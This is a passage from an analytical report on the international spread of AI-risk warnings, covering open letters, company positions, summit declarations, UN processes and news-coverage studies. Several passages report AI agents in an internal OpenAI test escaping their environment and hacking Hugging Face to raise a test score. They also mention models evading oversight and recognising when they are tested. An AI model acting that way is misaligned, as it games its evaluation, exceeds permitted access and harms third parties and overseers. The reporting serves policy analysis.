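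The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* gives a harsher view of the field's relation to China. According to the host's summary, Ahmed argues that much of the field's urgency is rooted in American hostility to China and the fear that an authoritarian state will build AGI first. This fits the talk of a race in some American companies, but it fits poorly with the dialogues and the Asian grants, whose donors are paying for people to talk to Chinese scientists.

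Companies fund safety work too, sometimes abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the American chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing power worth $250 million to research on AI agents in Britain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023. Manifund expects about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, though by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its ability to fund safety work depends on the company's success.

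Some funders have tried to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from policies its grantees support.

### Open letters since 2025

Three open letters since September 2025 have made different demands. The first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, came out during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Employees of AI companies published the third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026.

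| | AI red lines | Superintelligence statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | More than 200 prominent people at launch | More than 50,000 soon after launch | 1,134 at launch |
| Who could sign | Invited public figures and experts | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Addressed to | All governments | Governments and developers | The US government |
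| Demand | A binding international agreement on limits | A ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it | Help in building the means to slow AI development |

The figure for the second letter comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition, a term that makes sense mainly in American politics. The organisers of the red lines call aimed more deliberately at an international audience, and its signatories included former leaders of Ireland and Colombia.

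More is known about who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list on the day of its launch (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It contained 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and only 18 from all other companies. Nearly half the signatories therefore worked for Anthropic. All four named companies are American, but the list doesn't give nationalities, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 in early August.

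According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case one became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to stop or slow down. They were worried mainly about AI that speeds up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the result.

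Company leaders could probably sign because the text, like the extinction statement of 2023, required nothing of their companies immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a request for tools that nobody has to use yet. A milder demand attracts more powerful signatories but gives governments less to carry out.

A signature doesn't show how strongly the signer believes the text, what they would give up for it, or whether an official read it. The pause that the March 2023 letter called for didn't happen, despite thousands of signatures. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also knew that their employer might approve, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The 267 anonymous signatures are a little more informative, because the signers gained no public credit and presumably saw some risk in giving their names.

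### How companies became carriers in 2026

AI company leaders warned about extinction from AI in 2023, but in the summer of 2026 they began to argue publicly for the means to slow their own work. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development and let others verify the pause. A company or country that stops will want proof that its rivals have stopped too.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. They did so to get a higher score on an internal test, according to The Next Web. Coefficient Giving describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days and says that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation. Most earlier public arguments about loss of control had relied on reasoning or laboratory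 experiments, but this incident harmed another company. The agents did not permanently escape human control, so the breach is evidence for one early step in the argument, but not for the catastrophe it predicts.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared within days of the breach, but it probably took longer than that to prepare, because it had more than a thousand signatures and the approval of two companies. The breach is more likely to have attracted signatories and readers to the letter than to have prompted it.

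The day after publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports him saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. So the letter was partly an employees' appeal and partly a company's lobbying position. In its endorsement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it expected that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

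The companies were divided. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, and on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A week earlier, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others had backed a different letter, which presented open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as the path to safety. A foreign government looking to the American industry for guidance could have found support for either policy within the same fortnight.

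Companies also spread a definition of danger through their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too risky to release without more safeguards. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA's framework also covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the framework of Cohere, a Canadian company, covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Regulators who borrow from the typical framework will therefore get a narrow list of risks written by the companies they regulate.

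### Scientific panels

Governments find warnings easier to accept when they come from expert panels, partly because governments help choose the experts. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The independent experts who write the report decide its content, and it makes no policy recommendations.

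The 2026 edition, published in February, makes more cautious claims about loss of control than the open letters do. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. It also warns that safety testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. The breach of Hugging Face came five months later, so the report's assessment of current systems is already somewhat old.

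Some of the people who spread the warning in 2023 also contributed to the report, including Bengio and Yi Zeng, a Chinese signatory of the March letter. Their fellow contributors include experts with other priorities, and the report is milder than anything Bengio signed, which weakens the objection that it gives campaigners an official platform. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories cover much more than the companies' frameworks do, and they include fraud and effects on jobs, which are the main concerns of some officials.

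The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is closer to what von der Leyen proposed in 2023. The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This gives smaller and poorer countries more say over who assesses the evidence than they do with a report that began at a British summit.

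The panel's task is to summarise existing research in annual reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. So neither body can call for a pause, however alarming its findings. Both can tell governments how serious a danger is, but each government then chooses its own remedy, as von der Leyen did with the extinction statement.

### Do companies warn in order to protect themselves?

Critics of "Pacing the Frontier" suspected the companies of trying to keep newer competitors from catching up. New rules could do this because they often cost every company roughly the same amount, which a large company can afford but a start-up can't. A coordinated slowdown could also do this, because today's leaders would still be ahead when it ended.

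Anthropic's position on open-weight models gives the suspicion some support. According to Willison, the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that distillation could give an authoritarian government powerful AI, but a crackdown would also protect the company from cheaper competitors. Anthropic replies that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. This answers the broadest version of the charge, but measures short of a ban can still restrict competitors.

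Other evidence points the other way. Amodei has proposed a public agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could test the most capable models and block a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a body to review models before launch. Both proposals would apply first to the companies these men run. Zuckerberg's opposition doesn't settle the matter, because Meta is large enough to afford the rules but is behind the leaders and would lose from a freeze.

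Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two laboratories would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, which builds the dangerous system anyway. Each therefore keeps going, whatever the other does, unless somebody can enforce an agreement on both. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down, and the signatories concede that no company or country will slow down alone. They therefore call for an international effort, though their letter is addressed to a single government.

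The dilemma explains why a company wouldn't stop by itself, but it is a weaker excuse for refusing smaller sacrifices. For example, a laboratory could let outsiders inspect its security without falling far behind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting supervised inspections between frontier laboratories, and the prize was still open on 1 November 2026. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting such inspections, or by still supporting a rule after learning how much it would burden the company, than by signing another warning.

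Self-interest also can't explain where the warning came from. Bostrom published the central argument in 2014, when no company was selling large language models, and many people who accept it today own no shares in AI companies. Commercial motives are a better reason to examine the remedies companies propose, especially those that would mainly restrict their competitors.

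## What governments sign: comparing the texts of international declarations

Scientific panels leave the choice of remedy to governments, and the declarations governments sign show what they could agree on. Six major texts on advanced AI appeared between November 2023 and November 2026. Four came from a series of summits at Bletchley Park (Britain), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Norway and Finland launched the fifth, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September 2026. The sixth, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came from a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026.

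A joint text is harder to produce than a speech because several governments have to accept the same words. But none of the six texts is a treaty, so a country that ignores one does not break international law.

| Text | Gravest danger it mentions | Who should act | Testing | Binding? (typical verb) | Access to benefits | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm; "issues of control" | Mainly frontier developers | Expected of developers | No ("resolve") | Help for developing countries to build capacity | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
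| Seoul, May 2024 | AI that can "evade human oversight" (ministers' text) | Developers, governments, safety institutes | Governments promote outside evaluation | No ("affirm") | Benefits to be "shared equitably" | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU. Not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Governments, companies, civil society | Not mentioned | No ("recognize") | First on the list of priorities | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first. Not the US or UK |
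| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Governments and industry, voluntarily | Shared tools and benchmarks | No ("take note") | Main subject | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, including the US, UK, China and Russia |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI breaking into real-world systems | Companies, governments, UN members | "Mandatory" before release | No ("call for") | Gap between countries must not widen | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch. Not the US, China, UK, France, Japan or India |
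| Paris call, November 2026 | "Loss of control" | Governments and developers | Independent, "where appropriate" | No ("commit") | AI "widely available to all" | 6 countries and 10 companies on the day. Not the US, China, Google or Meta |

The word "catastrophic" appears only in the first of these texts, and "loss of control" only in the last. None of them contains the words "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Governments have jointly accepted that people might lose control of AI systems, but they have not repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in these texts.

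### The four summits

Britain called the Bletchley summit to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI, then lists bias, privacy and other familiar concerns, and only then turns to frontier models. The signatories say these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They say the harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that both are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

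The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems, who should test them. Governments "encourage" openness about these tests, and each may regulate according to its own circumstances. Combining a grave warning with light duties probably helped to bring in both the United States and China. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both countries signed. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

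At Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, endorsed a separate statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. So from the beginning, only some of the governments that acknowledged the danger also talked to companies about testing for it.

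The Seoul summit produced three documents, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. In the main declaration, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and didn't mention catastrophe or control. In an annex, they said they intended to build a network of public bodies for AI safety science. The South Korean newspaper Maeil Business considered the addition of innovation and inclusiveness the summit's biggest achievement (*Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*).

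The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on a much more detailed text than the Bletchley one. They said that severe risks could come from models that can help people make chemical or biological weapons, that evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or that replicate and adapt without human permission. They planned to work out at what point such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France. Mexico and New Zealand were part of this group, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all backed the Bletchley text, were not.

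The Paris statement of February 2025 omits the thresholds. Its only mention of "risks" concerns AI's effect on the integrity of information. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, but their own list of priorities begins with making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. They also discussed jobs, energy use and market concentration. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so the series has never covered military AI.

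The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, which organises events on climate policy, later counted 61 countries. Business Standard reported that China signed but the United States and Britain refused. Britain had started the series as a safety summit, while the second Trump administration wanted fewer restraints on AI. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence, since a government may reject a text for being too weak or too strong.

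The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 goes further in the same direction. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", while "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest it comes to a warning is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", and the signatories then support "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the text deals with access to AI infrastructure, skills and useful applications. For example, the signatories take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a non-binding framework for giving more countries the basic resources to build and use AI.

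An unusually broad group endorsed the text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the total as 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later. Countries with so little in common could agree on the text partly because it required nothing difficult of them. India wanted a summit about development and access, and by that standard the summit succeeded.

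### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Seven months later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a much more pointed text. The Finnish president's office gives it in full as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At launch it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed:

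- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission
- Asia and the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- Elsewhere: Australia and Canada

In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later, probably because she included Finland twice. Other leaders could still join the call, so the list may have grown since.

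Unlike the Bletchley signatories, who wrote about what AI might do, the leaders who signed in September 2026 described what it had already done: "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", exploiting vulnerabilities and getting into real-world systems without permission. They don't give examples, but the description closely fits the breach of Hugging Face in July. They also cite leading scientists and executives who warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Both the breach and the companies' warnings that summer therefore seem to have influenced the text.

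The leaders make three requests. Companies should write open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

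The word "mandatory" is stronger than anything in the four summit texts, but the leaders weaken it by asking companies to develop the protocols that would include mandatory testing. They do not promise to pass a law, and a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. They also ask states only to "explore" creating the new institution.

The third request became stronger in translation. According to a fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) of the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, the institution could summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, the thresholds concern what AI systems can do, and states meet when a system reaches one. The Norwegian wording makes the states the offenders, which suggests something closer to a court. Such a small change can give readers in one country a different idea of what their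 government has signed.

The call also frames AI as a question of access. The leaders want to control risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and to give every region scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. Combining precaution with development, as the Rio Declaration did, may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign the call.

The two initiators seem to differ somewhat on how fast AI should develop. Støre told NRK that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb listed competing, cooperating and slowing down as three choices, and preferred cooperation. The call includes no request to slow down.

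NRK asked the Norwegian digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such a call would change. He conceded that the question was fair but said Norway had little choice but to use all its diplomatic and political tools, since a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing from the list, so the governments with the most direct power over the leading laboratories had not committed to the call.

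### The Paris call of November 2026

France had not signed the September text, but it hosted the meeting for the next one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people joined the meeting by video on 9 November. They included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, although the United States did not sign.

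The official copies of the text list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). It also lists four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, and notes that others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The three extra states probably joined within hours of the meeting. It is unclear why Sakana AI is missing.

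The wording also differs. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the need for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy, which may be an earlier draft, lacks "verification". In arms control, that word means checking that others keep their promises. It matters more than most because Anthropic's proposal in June for a pause had depended on verification.

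The Paris call is the only one of the six texts that companies signed alongside governments, and its promises are more practical than those of the earlier texts. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

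Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the July breach happened during an internal test, before any release. The phrase "within their control" leaves out open-weight models that other people have downloaded, since the developer can't switch those off. The signatories also acknowledge that a model's safeguards can be removed after release, but they say only that addressing this is important.

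The Paris call is weaker on testing than the September one. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. The signatories also make a firmer-sounding promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but it applies only where such standards exist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that American federal policy was still voluntary that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft may therefore have promised little beyond what they were already doing at home.

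The proposal for an international institution also became weaker. In September, leaders wanted UN members to explore creating one, but the November signatories only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris call was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The complaint is fair, given that ministers in Seoul had planned to identify such limits two and a half years earlier.

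Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, appear on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list. The Paris meeting added France, its host, and several important companies, but lost most of the earlier coalition. One possible reason is that the meeting was small and organized quickly.

A week later the United States led its own declaration, which Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Its ten signatories include Britain and Japan, which the Dutch government lists under the Paris call, as well as Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined the September one. These governments evidently see no conflict between protecting AI from outsiders and protecting people from it. The American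 government accepted a joint text only on protecting AI from outsiders.

### The United Nations

Unlike summit hosts, who can choose their guests, the UN has to include all its member states. It invited all 193 to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which the General Assembly had created the year before. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum at which all member states met with companies, researchers and civil society.

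More than 1,500 written submissions arrived during the six months of preparation. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People who send submissions are not a random sample, but the result fits the pattern of the summit texts. When nearly every government is invited, access to AI becomes the main subject, because most countries have few data centres and no frontier laboratory. The UN's scientific panel reported in Geneva that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

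Secretary-General António Guterres tried to address both concerns. He warned against letting people "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programming by telling an AI roughly what one wants and not checking the code. He also called for guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons. The scientific panel came close to the weak form of the precautionary principle when it warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. But its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence.

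AI came up repeatedly when the General Assembly began its annual debate on 22 September, the day after the Nordic call. Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, by the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), reports that Guterres argued that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage shared existential risks and that AI called for a response on the same level. This comparison is stronger than any in the six declarations. A Secretary-General can make it more easily than a group of states can, because he doesn't need Washington or Beijing to agree to the wording.

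Other leaders raised their own priorities. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and promoting a race without ethical limits. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that unequal benefits from AI would deepen inequality. Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the means to audit the systems it uses.

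The Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September. 정 reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek were expected to take part. Unlike the dialogue or the summits, the Council can adopt decisions that bind every member state. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and none of them had signed the September call. The Paris call lists the Security Council meeting among the efforts it builds on, but doesn't mention any decision from it.

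Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July in which policy experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems. The future of the Geneva dialogue is also uncertain, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### From safety to opportunity and back?

In a common account, governments began with safety at Bletchley, turned to economic opportunity in Paris and New Delhi, and returned to safety in the autumn of 2026. Word counts support this outline. "Risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the 2025 Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. It then appears five times in the September call, which is less than a page long, and 12 times in the Paris call.

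Seoul fits the account less well. The leaders' declaration mentions risk only four times and gives innovation equal standing with safety, so the turn towards opportunity had begun by May 2024. But the ministers' statement from the same summit mentions risk 22 times and describes how a model might escape oversight more specifically than any of the other five texts. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the summit, which may explain why governments both broadened the agenda and made the warning more specific.

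The return to safety also has less support than it appears. The September call began with 20 countries and the Paris call with six, compared with 87 on the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June 2026 favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The autumn texts show that a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries wanted to call attention to control, although the June statement alone would suggest that governments were still moving towards opportunity. Some of these countries may have held this view for years but had no text to sign.

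Much of the difference between the summits comes from their hosts. Each host chose the name, the guests and the main themes of the first draft, and each text reflects what its host wanted to be known for. A host's interests can also change, as Britain's did. Ritchie and colleagues report that a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI as early as 2018, and that the same committee considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence. When the summit took place five years later, after the release of ChatGPT, it focused on frontier models.

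France shows how much a declaration's wording can change even when the host stays the same. It produced both the mild statement of February 2025 and the Paris call of November 2026 under the same president, but the two texts describe danger very differently. This is partly because 58 countries had to accept the first text and only six the second. The breach in July and the companies' own warnings probably mattered as well. Macron had not given up his earlier aims, though. In September he told the UN that France intended to compete in frontier AI, and the Paris call opens with AI's contribution to economic, scientific and social progress before it turns to risk.

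The records of individual countries show even more clearly that a signature is weak evidence of what a government believes. Only Canada and the Netherlands signed a text on all six occasions. Within nine months they endorsed a declaration that never mentions risk and another that lists loss of control. Both governments probably found each text acceptable, saw little disadvantage in signing, and thought that staying out would reduce their influence. They are unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly. The only texts that both the United States and China signed were those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and the New Delhi text does not mention the danger they had acknowledged at Bletchley.

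Most of the bargaining took place before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the EU treated the 2025 Paris statement as a non-binding instrument. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all its delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. For the New Delhi summit, the Council circulated a "revised" text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), nine days before governments adopted the declaration. The final version corrects some grammar but is otherwise almost identical.

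These papers show that speeches and arguments at the summits did not shape the wording. They do not show who kept the word "safety" out of the New Delhi text, or whether anybody had tried to put it in. Earlier drafts with each government's comments would show this, and whether a country such as Canada asked for stronger language and then dropped the request.

Britain may get the next chance to bring back the United States, China and India, which joined neither of the autumn texts. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. All three countries are members, so Britain would have to negotiate any passage on loss of control with them.

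## How news media in different countries cover AI risk

Much of the public learns about AI risk from the news. Researchers study this coverage through content analysis, sorting many articles into categories and counting how many fall into each. A language model now often does the sorting, and the researchers check its labels against a sample they labelled themselves. The counts show which dangers journalists mention in each country, which is some evidence of how far a warning has spread.

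### Risks in the news of 27 countries

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and found more than 1.2 million links. They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They could not retrieve about three quarters of these because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets.

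The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each negative effect in a sentence, and label each summary with one risk from a list. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,060 summaries and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o did much worse, with an average F1 score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where missed cases and wrong labels lower the score. The researchers therefore compared regions only on the six groups of risks in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases.

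| Share of articles with a negative effect that mention the risk | All 27 countries | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate speech, extremism) | 8.3% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
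| Existential | 7.2% | 9.0% | 6.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. Environmental risks, the sixth group, appeared in only 1.9% of articles worldwide.

Outlets in every region covered societal risks most, followed by legal risks. African outlets mentioned societal risks more often than outlets in any other region (55.6%) and existential risks less often. Legal risks had a smaller share of coverage in Asia (29.5%) than in Oceania (38.3%). In the Middle East, societal risks had their lowest share (43.0%) and content safety its highest (15.6%). Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence and a shared sense of what makes news may explain why English-language coverage is so similar across regions.

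### How much the existential-risk figures show

The existential category included stories about extinction and about misaligned AI or a loss of control that leads to war. Among articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI, Europe and the Middle East had the highest share in this category, at 9.0%. Fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI mentioned an existential risk.

The gap between Europe and North America is 2.3 percentage points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, because both regions contributed thousands of articles. Chance could explain the similar gap between the Middle East and North America, because the Middle East contributed only about 1,500 articles and many of those mentioned no negative effect. Many articles also cover the same few events, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent articles would be.

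GPT-4o's mistakes are a bigger problem. The two researchers had labelled 38 summaries as existential. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o found 36 of these and wrongly added 12 others, so about a quarter of its existential labels were wrong. If it made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, Europe would still be ahead, with a true share of about 7.1% compared with 5.3% in North America. But the gap would disappear if 65% of the labels were right in Europe and 85% in North America, and a check of 48 labels is too small to rule that out. The prompt printed in the appendix also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o found nearly all the true cases anyway, so it may have relied on the category's name.

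The regional samples also come mostly from a few countries. British and Irish outlets supplied 87% of the European articles, while France and Germany together supplied under 7%. Israeli outlets supplied 92% of the articles from the Middle East. The sample includes no Latin American country. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%, a gap as large as the one between Europe and North America. In Oceania, right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 23.1% of articles, but this may be just 3 articles out of 13.

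The figures suggest that existential risk was a minor theme in the English-language press everywhere, though it may have been slightly more common in Britain and Ireland than in North America. Differences this small can't explain why governments reacted so differently to the warnings.

### Six countries compared

The same three researchers used a better-tested classification in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in six countries into the seven risk groups of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o reached an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 summaries they had labelled by hand. The articles come from the same database and period as the 27-country sample, so the two studies probably overlap a good deal and don't count as independent evidence.

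| Share of articles with a negative effect | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| AI system safety and failures | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
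| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
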